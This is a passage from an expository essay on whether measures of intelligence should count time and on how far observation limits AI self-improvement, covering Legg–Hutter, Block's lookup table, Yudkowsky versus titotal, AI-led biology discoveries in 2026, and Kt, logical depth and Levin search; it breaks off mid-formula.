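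Legg and Hutter deliberately left time out of their definition of intelligence. Several earlier definitions require an intelligent system to cope with limited resources, and they consider this requirement either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. If they aren't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

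The rat example shows that having a smaller brain doesn't make an animal count as more intelligent. It leaves open whether speed matters, because the imagined rat presumably thinks about as fast as a person. If it took a year to answer each question, fewer people would call it as intelligent as a human.

Elsewhere in the paper, Legg and Hutter themselves rely on a time limit. They criticise a definition by W. D. Smith that tests agents only on problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They write that agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough let them also solve difficult problems in the larger class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. But given enough time, a simple program can already solve these problems by trying every candidate solution, so the breakthrough would make agents more intelligent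 only if time counts.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) argue in *Measuring universal intelligence* that a measure of intelligence should take time into account. They ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. If it can, they point out, building an intelligent system looks easier than it is, because exhaustive search would be enough. They acknowledge that psychologists class intelligence tests as tests of potential, not speed, on the grounds that dull people seem unable to solve many hard problems even in unlimited time. This is probably true of people, but a program with unlimited time can solve any problem by brute force if it can check the answers.

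Their test needs no prior knowledge of how fast or how intelligent the agent is. It works like this:

1. Set the time slot to one microsecond and the complexity level to 1.
2. Choose an environment of about that complexity that the agent hasn't met before.
3. Let the agent act in it until the time slot ends, and record its average reward, which lies between −1 and 1. The environments are balanced so that random actions earn 0 on average.
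4. Raise the complexity level if the reward was positive and lower it if the reward was negative.
5. Make the time slot half as long again and return to step 2.

The score is the average reward over all the environments so far, and the examiner can stop at any point. A longer test gives a more reliable score.

Rewarding speed creates opportunities to cheat. If the test added up rewards, a very fast agent that was barely better than random could score well just by acting often, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe average the rewards instead. But then an agent could act quickly and at random until it happened to be ahead, and stop. To prevent this, the test disregards more of the agent's latest actions the longer the agent stays idle. If an agent takes 20 actions in the first second of a ten-second slot and then stops, only the first two count.

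Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but this happens very slowly. An agent that needs a second to act scores zero in the first 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total. Each slot is 50% longer than the last, so the next 35 rounds take about seven weeks, after which zeros still make up half of the results. The examiner can avoid most of this by starting with a longer slot, but then how much speed matters depends on that choice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version that counts actions instead of seconds and so ignores the agent's speed.

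A test that counts time has to separate the time an agent spends thinking from the time it needs to express the result. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose illness made him communicate very slowly. A conventional intelligence test would have put him at a severe disadvantage, and they reject this as a reason to deny his intelligence.

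### Lookup tables and slow machines

A machine can also answer quickly without thinking at the time. The philosopher Ned Block describes one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It is meant to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A huge team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on.

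Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else.

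Legg and Hutter reply that if an agent can solve a huge range of problems, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, also rejects his conclusion, but by arguing that the machine's verbal behaviour itself reveals its lack of intelligence.

Block's machine is a problem for K as well, because K doesn't distinguish a program that works out its replies from a list of all the replies it would give. Suppose a program of moderate length could simulate Aunt Bertha. Running it on everything a judge might type would fill the table, so the table's K would be hardly higher than the program's.

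The judge can't tell them apart by the speed of their replies either, if the machine can search its table quickly. The difference is the work that went into the table. Even if the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasted 30 turns, the table would need 10^90 branches, while simulating Aunt Bertha through a single conversation takes only 30 replies. Anyone who includes time in a measure of intelligence therefore has to specify whether preparation counts. The AlphaZero commenter counts only the time that the user still has to wait, which is reasonable for someone choosing an opponent, but someone deciding whether to train the program has to count the 10^20 games.

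Machines that do their thinking when asked, but extremely slowly, raise the opposite problem. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. From outside, the room seems to understand the language, but Searle argued that nothing in it does. If each answer took a billion steps and the person carried out one a second, the first answer would take about 32 years. Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987) returns to Searle's argument. A blog post, *Not so fast, says Daniel Dennett* (2014), reports at second hand that Dennett dismissed contraptions that would imitate a mind with levers and pulleys because they are too slow. The post describes the reply as apt, at least initially, since a computer in slow motion would fail the Turing test.

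The machine would fail because the judge doesn't slow down too. If the judge also took a billion times as long over everything, the conversation would seem normal to both sides. So slowness counts against a machine only relative to something that runs at a different speed.

### Faster minds and deadlines

Hutter uses the same observation to argue that an explosion in speed need not be an explosion in intelligence. If a computer runs a whole simulated world twice as fast, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, which would appear to slow down. Yudkowsky's civilisation would go through the same history on a faster computer, and only the outsider waiting for an answer would benefit.

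If an agent speeds up and its environment doesn't, the agent has more time to think about each observation, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions. But he hesitates to equate speed with intelligence, observing that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He also asks whether the faster of two algorithms that give the same output for every input is more intelligent, but leaves the question open.

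Suppose two programs solve the same kind of puzzle and always give the same answers, but for a puzzle of size n, the first takes 2^n steps and the second takes n^3. With unlimited time, they are equally good. If the answer has to arrive within a trillion steps, the first can solve puzzles up to size 39 and the second up to size 10,000. The deadline therefore makes them behave differently. On a puzzle of size 50, for example, only the second gives an answer.

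On a computer a thousand times faster, the first program would get only from size 39 to size 49 by the same deadline. An AI would gain far more by replacing the first method with the second than from any realistic improvement in hardware. This matters for a sealed program, which can't acquire more hardware but can look for better methods. Hutter considers an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power implausible, even with better algorithms, but he gives little argument for this. How much a program can gain from better methods depends on how much faster the best possible methods are than its present ones.

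Deadlines also fit into Legg and Hutter's definition more easily than their remarks about resources suggest. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the definition already allows for an agent that does nothing on its turn. An environment could therefore keep sending observations and rewards while the agent is still computing, and give no reward for a late answer. A faster program would then get a higher score with no change to the formula. It is hard to decide how long a turn should last, though, since a nanosecond and a thousand years would favour very different agents.

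For some tasks, extra speed soon stops helping. Hutter's first example is noughts and crosses, where a perfect strategy is easy to find and more computing can't improve on it. A program could also find a perfect strategy for chess by searching every line of play to the end, but the search would take far too long on any real computer. A faster chess program can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter adds that many learning algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible result, however much time they get.

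In other tasks, the agent runs short of information. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster receives a thousandth as many observations for each hour of its own thinking. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what it can do with them, and the AlphaZero commenter concedes that the agent cannot work out how a hidden coin has landed, however long it thinks.

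## The view that facts about the world must be observed

The AlphaZero commenter considers the hidden coin, which no amount of thought can reveal, the true core of Troynikov's argument. The third view of self-improvement gives this point more weight. Its supporters accept that a program can become faster and find better methods. But they think much of what it would need to know to cure a disease or design a reactor can, like the coin, be learned only by observation, so the pace of observation limits the pace of progress.

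The observation needed to answer a question can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that is as likely to be yes as no. Finding out which of N equally likely possibilities is true takes log₂ N bits on average. The coin takes one bit, and a card drawn from a pack of 52 takes 5.7. A player who identifies the card by asking yes-or-no questions, splitting the remaining cards as evenly as possible each time, needs 5.8 questions on average, because 52 cards can't always be halved exactly.

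Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) states the rule behind this count, which is that no one can expect a single bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If the answer to a question is yes with probability p, a yes eliminates 1 − p of the probability and a no eliminates p. The expected share eliminated is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A yes to "Is it the queen of hearts?" eliminates 51 of the 52 cards, but on average the question eliminates less than 4% of the probability.

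Intelligence helps a player choose questions. A player who names one card at a time needs more than 26 questions on average, while a better player needs fewer than six. No player, however intelligent, can average fewer than 5.7.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the whole universe in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he writes that looking at the stars is good for working out where in the universe one is. A program with unlimited computing power that knew the laws of physics could simulate every planet, but nothing in the simulation would show which planet it was on. If 10^22 planets were equally likely, it would need about 73 bits, or roughly nine typed characters, to pick out the right one. It would need far more if quantum physics makes many versions of history equally real. Yudkowsky thinks that finding our Earth among all of them would take about as much information as listing the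 positions of its atoms.

### Which of two things is the cause

The count assumes that the observations can tell the possibilities apart. Sometimes they can't, however many there are. Suppose a biologist has records of two genes, A and B, from a million cells:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 40% | 10% |
| A off | 10% | 40% |

The genes are in the same state in 80% of the cells, and the biologist wants to know whether A controls B or B controls A. In the first model, A is on in half of the cells, and B copies A's state 80% of the time and takes the opposite state otherwise. Both genes are then on in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the cells, and only A is on in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The second model swaps the roles of A and B and gives the same four numbers in the table.

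Any set of such records is therefore equally probable under both models. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the evidence. That ratio is always 1 here, so records from a billion more cells would not change the odds. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help to choose between the models either, because they are mirror images and their descriptions are equally long.

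An experiment does break it. The biologist takes new cells and forces A on in all of them. If A controls B, then B will be on in 80% of them. If B controls A, B will be on in only 50%, as before. One cell proves little, since B may well be on in either case. When A really is the cause, each cell adds on average

0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

of evidence for the first model, so about 72 cells are typically enough to reach odds of a million to one. A hidden third factor might also control both genes. Forcing A on would then leave B at 50%, just as in the second model, so the biologist would have to force B as well to tell those two apart.

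Passive records can sometimes help establish the direction of causation. A record of timing might show that A always changes first. Statisticians can also sometimes infer the direction from a third variable or from the shape of the random errors, if they make assumptions about how causes behave. If another laboratory has already forced A on and saved the results, a sealed program that holds them can learn the answer by reading them, though someone had to intervene and observe first.

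### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* against people who accept that a given amount of data limits what one can deduce, but then assume that the limit must be low. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that only makes sense as seen from Earth. Each change is one bit. After a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits form a picture of 512 by 256 cells, and the flickering stops for ten years.

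Scientists test their theories of the picture by showing its first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the rest, then checking how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories survive. One is that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under fixed rules. When a second picture starts to arrive, the scientists need only its first 128 bits to choose the five-dimensional theory. After the third picture, the scientists make a major change to their theory of how the objects move, but later pictures add little.

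Yudkowsky writes that even this civilisation learns far less from its data than the Solomonoff predictor would. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023. The reply grants that the first few frames would be worth a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, a program might work out that it was a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame could reveal that it was accelerating. After that, the gains shrink quickly. Frame 21 of a steady fall shows hardly anything that the first 20 didn't.

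The frames also fit many rival explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull equally on everything. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an object outside the picture about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, which is a lot to assume from three frames. If there are two apples, they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because it omits dividing by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. As titotal points out, nobody measures such an attraction by accident. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory,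 but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish between data fitting a theory and data ruling out its rivals. Data fit a theory if the theory makes them reasonably probable, but they rule out its rivals only if the rivals make them much less probable. Over a fall of one metre, the positions that general relativity and Newton's theory predict for the apple differ by about 10^−16 metres, roughly a tenth of the width of a proton. The frames therefore fit both theories equally well and leave the odds between them unchanged. If a program for general relativity is 500 bits longer than one that makes everything accelerate downwards, the Solomonoff predictor gives it a prior probability about 2^500 times lower, and three frames of an apple don't reduce that difference.

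Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence could think of general relativity by the third frame. It could also think of it before the first, since, as he notes, Bernhard Riemann had invented the geometry long before Einstein needed it. titotal takes him to mean that the program would give the theory a decent probability, and that stronger claim is very doubtful. Yudkowsky's own story supports the doubt, because a whole civilisation still had two candidate theories after ten years of thought, and about two minutes of observation eliminated one of them.

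A defender could answer that three frames of ordinary webcam video contain some 22 million bits, while the equations of general relativity fit into a few thousand. The defender could add that very few short programs would reproduce all the grass, shadows and reflections in a real scene. But bits support a theory only if it predicts them better than its rivals do. To illustrate this, titotal shows pictures of an apple and a field of grass, then reveals that both were made with graphics software that contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. A photograph may well hold more clues than a rendering, but the defender would still have to name a detail that general relativity predicts better than simpler theories do.

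The history of general relativity supports Yudkowsky better than the apple does. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 using existing data. A better reasoner might have done so decades earlier. The other famous test, the bending of starlight near the sun, needed a new observation, which astronomers made during an eclipse in 1919.

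One could partly measure how many other discoveries could be made from existing records. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI all the knowledge available before a historical breakthrough, and nothing later, to see whether it makes the breakthrough itself. Success would show that the older records were enough, but failure would be harder to interpret, because either the AI's reasoning or the records might have been inadequate.

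A program that knew all the relevant laws of physics would still have two reasons to observe. The first is that observing can replace a calculation that is too long to finish (though some people would call the result of a calculation an observation too). The equation for the electrons in a crystal is about a century old, but solving it exactly is hopeless for most materials. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons, and even if space is divided into only ten points along each dimension, a full description of their state takes 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations and check them against measurements of real crystals. The second reason is that some facts can't be calculated from the laws at all. For example, a real piece of silicon contains impurities that no law of physics specifies, so anyone who wants to know how that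 piece behaves has to test it.

### How fast experiments can go

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the opposite view "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems such as cancer and ageing by thought alone. Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary experiments have not been done yet. Those experiments have to run at the speed of living cells, and the only sure way to find out whether a treatment lengthens human life is to wait. Simulations can shorten some of the waiting, but Kelly observes that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and someone then has to check that the omission didn't matter.

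His point about the literature is weaker than his point about waiting. Nobody knows what a much better reader would find in the literature, and a decisive clue can go unused for half a century, as happened with Mercury's orbit.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue in part that much of the knowledge organisations rely on isn't written down, so a model can't acquire it by reading. In areas such as medicine and economic policy, learning more means experimenting on people, and cost and ethics limit how fast that can happen. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because some of what decides an election can't be known in advance. To that extent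 an election is like the coin. Only a record of forecasts can show how large the unknowable part is and how close human forecasters already come to the limit it sets.

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton start from much the same premise but are far more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems have used up most of the good human-written data, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition not in it. A system trained to imitate the reasoning of 300 years ago would have approached every physical problem in Newton's terms. People got beyond those terms by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton conclude that AI agents should do the same and learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or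 the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They also count a system's attempts to satisfy a proof checker as experience, which is a loose use of the word unless a proof checker is part of the world. They see the need to observe as a reason to let AI interact with the world, not as an argument against self-improving AI.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks what the marginal returns to intelligence are. Marginal returns, a term from economics, are the extra output from one more unit of something. He argues that the returns to intelligence are low when something else limits progress. Biology experiments, for example, have to wait for cells and animals to grow. Particle physicists already have more theories than data, so a far more intelligent theorist might not get much further without a bigger accelerator. But Amodei expects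 that intelligence can be used to get around many of these limits in time, for instance by designing laboratory tests that replace slow animal studies. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

That is a bold forecast, but it isn't thinkism, because the AI Amodei describes runs experiments as well as designing them and analysing the results. He and Kelly agree that experiments are necessary, but disagree about how few are needed and how fast they can be done. The arithmetic of medical trials partly supports Amodei. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many. Better thinking before a trial can therefore reduce the amount of observation required by producing a better drug, but it can't speed up whatever follow-up the trial still needs.

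### An enzyme, a particle and a lung drug

Three cases from 2026 show how the work divides between computing and observing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported in September that agents running the company's AI model, Claude, had found the system by searching DNA databases. Biologists had filled these databases with sequences from seawater, soil and other habitats, and nobody knows what most of the genes do. The researchers gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to the 20 most promising.

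In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that an AI agent noticed a long, odd series of repeats in the DNA of jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats are next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Each one is about 200 DNA letters long, and a partner gene accompanies the series. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing, as a strange repeat of this kind. The agents also reanalyzed raw data from a 2022 experiment, in which other scientists had recorded the viral RNA in infected microbes, and found that the infected cells make large amounts of RNA from the repeats.

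All of that was stored data, so a sealed program with the same files could have found the same pattern. But nobody could tell from the files what the enzymes do. In early October, Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that their function was still unknown, so it was unclear whether the system would be useful for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists were turning to laboratory experiments to find out.

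The credit is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He came across them in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group hadn't published its findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of taking his work on purpose. He told reporters he thought it more plausible that experts had steered the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. If he is right, the agents inferred less on their own than Anthropic implied, though the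 pattern was still in the existing sequences.

The second search involved more laboratory work. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986 and whose function is still unknown. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for the main vault protein and found similar proteins in bacteria and in the viruses that infect them. They then put candidate genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. Fifteen of the genes yielded protein that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte found the database result unsurprising, because earlier studies had hinted at it, and considered the experimental confirmation the real advance.

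The observation still to come is much slower for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). A first randomised trial in 71 patients gave encouraging results. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

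Those results fit the theory that the drug works. But the trial had so few patients, and lasted only 12 weeks, that chance may have produced much of the difference, and the benefit may fade. The next trial is meant to settle this with 320 patients at 47 centres in China. It works like the gene experiment, on a larger scale. The investigators assign the drug or a placebo at random, because people who chose the drug might differ in other ways from people who didn't, and they follow everyone for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

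## Complexity measures that count time, and how past data speeds up search

A program that can't observe anything new may still benefit from computing longer on the data it already has. K doesn't measure that benefit, but several related measures count the steps a program takes as well as its length. They lead to a general search method, which we can use to calculate how much faster a solver becomes by learning from old problems.

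### Adding the logarithm of the running time

Leonid Levin's measure Kt charges a program for its length and for the logarithm of its running time:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t(p) : U(p) = x },

where t(p) is the number of steps p takes. A program that runs twice as long costs one extra bit.

This makes a great difference for pi. The short program with the slow series needs 10^1,000,000,000 steps to compute a billion digits. The logarithm of that number is 3.3 billion, so under Kt this program scores about as high as one that contains all the digits and prints them. Suppose that a program with a better series is 5,000 bits long and takes 10^14 steps. Its time adds only 47 bits, so the Kt of the digits is at most about 5,050. For coin flips, Kt is almost the same as K, because the shortest program for 3.3 billion flips contains them all and prints them, and the time this takes adds only 32 bits.

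Unlike K, Kt is computable, though the calculation is too slow to be practical. A program that simply contains x and prints it sets an upper limit on Kt(x). Any program that beats this limit must halt within a known number of steps, so a computer can run every candidate for that long and ignore the ones that haven't finished.

Kt also loosens the non-increase of information. Suppose a program for x takes s steps, and a program f then takes t steps to turn x into f(x). The combined program takes s + t steps, and the logarithm of a sum is at most one more than the sum of the logarithms. So

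Kt(f(x)) ≤ Kt(x) + |f| + log t + c,

and a computation can add the logarithm of its own running time. That isn't many bits. A computer that had taken 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have added about 118. The constant c, which depends on the choice of universal machine, can easily be larger, a drawback that *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) notes for a similar bound.

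### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett wanted to know what increases when matter organises itself. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he imagines a sealed aquarium under a lamp, containing only dead chemicals. If the aquarium is as large as the Earth, it may eventually fill with fish and green plants. K doesn't capture this change, because K is highest for coin flips, which have no organisation. Bennett instead proposed logical depth, which measures how long a short program must run to produce an object.

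In *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008), the depth of x at significance level b is the fewest steps in which a program at most b bits longer than the shortest one outputs x. If the shortest program for a billion digits of pi used the slow series and was 1,000 bits long, the depth would be more than 10^1,000,000,000 steps at b = 0, but at most 10^14 at b = 4,000. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, construct a sequence of strings along which the effect on depth of raising b by a single bit grows faster than any computable function.

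With the same illustrative program lengths, the measures compare as follows for three strings of 3.3 billion bits:

| String | K in bits | Kt in bits | Depth in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | a few hundred | 32 more than K | about 3 billion |
| A billion digits of pi | at most 1,000 | at most 5,050 | at most 10^14 |
| Coin flips | about 3.3 billion | 32 more than K | about 3 billion |

Coin flips and zeros are both shallow, even though K is high for coin flips and low for zeros. Bennett's tentative example of a deep string is the second million digits of pi. They look random, and the only short program he knew for computing them was slow, though he adds that nobody has proved them deep. Pi now looks like a weak example, because computing a billion digits takes only about 30,000 times as many steps as printing them. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) mentions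 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If one exists, a short program can find it by checking all possible proofs in order, so the proof's K is low, but the program would run for an astronomically long time. The proof is deep if no program of similar length produces it much faster.

Bennett distinguishes depth from age. An old rock is shallow if a computer can quickly simulate its uneventful history, whereas a fossil is deep because it could hardly exist without a long evolution. Under his "slow growth law", no fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. K lacks this property in the case of AlphaZero. The untrained program is shallow, and the player produced by a very long run of self-play is probably deep, unless someone finds a shortcut to it. But depth measures work, not usefulness. A program that spent the same time repeatedly scrambling a number might produce something just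 as deep but worthless.

Past progress in compressing a string x can help predict whether more computation will compress it further. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study how the length of the shortest program that produces x within r steps falls as r increases. The length hardly falls for coin flips, but for a deep string it keeps falling even at very large r. They prove that the probability of another drop shrinks exponentially with the gap since the last one, and they find the same trend in experiments with three simple kinds of computer. A program could use such a rule to decide when to stop working on one thing and try another.

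### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies the same idea to prediction. In its simplest form, a speed prior divides the Solomonoff predictor's weight for each program by the program's running time, which gives 2^−|p|/t(p). (Schmidhuber's own formula differs in detail.)

In the example of pi, the Solomonoff predictor gives the slow program 2^4000 times as much weight as the fast one, while the speed prior gives nearly all the weight to the fast one. Both programs print the same digits, so the difference in weight doesn't affect the predictions. It does when a slow program and a fast one fit the data equally well but predict different continuations. The speed prior may then favour the fast program even if it is longer, which makes sense if whatever produced the data also had limited time. For coin flips, both methods give heads and tails about equal probability on the next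 flip.

### Universal search

A computer can also look for programs in an order that takes both length and time into account. Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, introduced the method in a paper of two pages. It applies to any problem whose answers a verifier can check, such as finding the factors of a large number, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. A version in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) works like this:

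1. Set a budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Take all programs of at most log T bits, shortest first, and run each one for T × 2^−|p| steps.
3. When a program outputs an answer, check it with the verifier and count the checking as part of that program's time. Stop if the answer is correct.
4. If no program succeeds, double T and return to step 2.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets four.

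Suppose there is a program of L bits that finds the answer and has it checked in t steps. It finishes once its share, T × 2^−L, reaches t, which happens when T reaches 2^L × t. Because the programs are self-delimiting, their shares add up to no more than the whole budget, so each round takes at most T steps. The earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, and doubling overshoots the necessary budget by less than a factor of two. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

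4 × 2^L × t

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. Nobody has to know the successful program in advance, or even know that it exists.

Ignoring the factor of four, the search for a 60-bit solver that runs in a million steps takes about 2^60 times a million steps, or roughly 10^24. At a billion steps a second, that is about 36 million years, whereas running the solver would take a thousandth of a second.

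For any particular solver, the factor 2^L stays the same however large the problem becomes. In that sense, no method of factoring numbers can beat universal search by more than a constant factor. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) states this for search problems in general and describes the search as trying candidates in order of increasing Kt. But for a solver of only 300 bits, the constant is 2^300, or about 10^90. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a way to avoid this factor by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. That search also takes an enormous amount of computation, but only once for each solver. All of these guarantees depend on checking, and *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that Levin's method assumes a fast way to verify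 candidates, which many real tasks don't have.

### Solomonoff's plan to learn from solved problems

The factor 2^L depends on how the solver is written down, which experience can change. If a program has solved similar problems and given short names to the routines their solutions share, it might describe the 60-bit solver in 20 bits. The search then takes about 10^12 steps, or 17 minutes instead of 36 million years, though the solver itself runs no faster.

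Ray Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) builds a plan for AI on this idea. It starts with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize, but the bets differ in price and in the probability of winning. To spend as little as possible on average before winning, a gambler should first place the bets with the highest probability of winning per dollar. A problem solver spends time instead of money. If one method has a 50% chance of working and takes ten hours, and another has a 10% chance and takes one hour, it should try the second one first. Solomonoff therefore tries candidates in order of increasing t/p, where t is the time needed to generate and test a candidate and p is its probability of being right. He shows that if the probabilities reflect everything the solver knows, searching in this order takes at most twice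 as long as the fastest possible search.

After each success, the system spends about as long updating its probabilities as it spent finding the solution. It looks for a shorter description that covers both its old knowledge and the new solution. In one of Solomonoff's examples, the system learns arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, +: 76". Its programs are written with seven symbols, three for the items before the colon and four for the operations of arithmetic. The program that adds the first two items uses three symbols, so it starts with a probability of 1/7³, or 1/343. After enough examples, the system finds that the program's first two symbols are nearly always the same from one example to the next, and that the plus sign in the line predicts the third. The probability of the right program rises to almost one, and a search that might have taken hundreds of attempts takes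 one or two.

Solomonoff compares this to the way Kepler's laws condensed Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which made Newton's laws easier to find. He also expects the system to take over its own updating eventually, since updating means finding the best description in a limited time, a kind of problem the system can already work on. In a later summary in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he writes that the entire system could effectively replace itself with a more efficient one, which is recursive self-improvement and requires no rise in K.

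In 1986, he admitted that he had programmed very little of this. Schmidhuber later built practical variants of universal search that store and reuse code from earlier tasks. One of them learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of discs after practising on simpler tasks.

Solomonoff called t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem, and he wanted a trainer to arrange problems so that each jump was small. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* includes the obvious objection that a trainer can do this only for things the trainer already knows. To learn something nobody knows, the system could run short searches on every piece of data it can find and build its own sequence from the few that succeed, but this would be very slow, according to the notes.

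### How much past data can help

Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto turn the link between experience and speed into a theorem in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025, revised 2026). They measure what old data and a new solution have in common by algorithmic mutual information:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. A novel and its copy in capital letters share nearly all of their information, while two separate series of coin flips almost certainly share next to none. Computing on x can hardly add to the amount it shares with y. "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime", as Levin puts it.

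Next, they need a measure of time for systems that guess, as language models do when they choose each word partly at random. A lucky guess can make a search look short. Suppose a program has to find a 40-bit key and has no better method than trying them all. It could guess the first ten bits and try every combination of the other 30. That takes about a billion steps instead of a trillion, but it succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts. Achille and Soatto therefore define the proper time of a solution as

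τ = min T(h)/ν(h),

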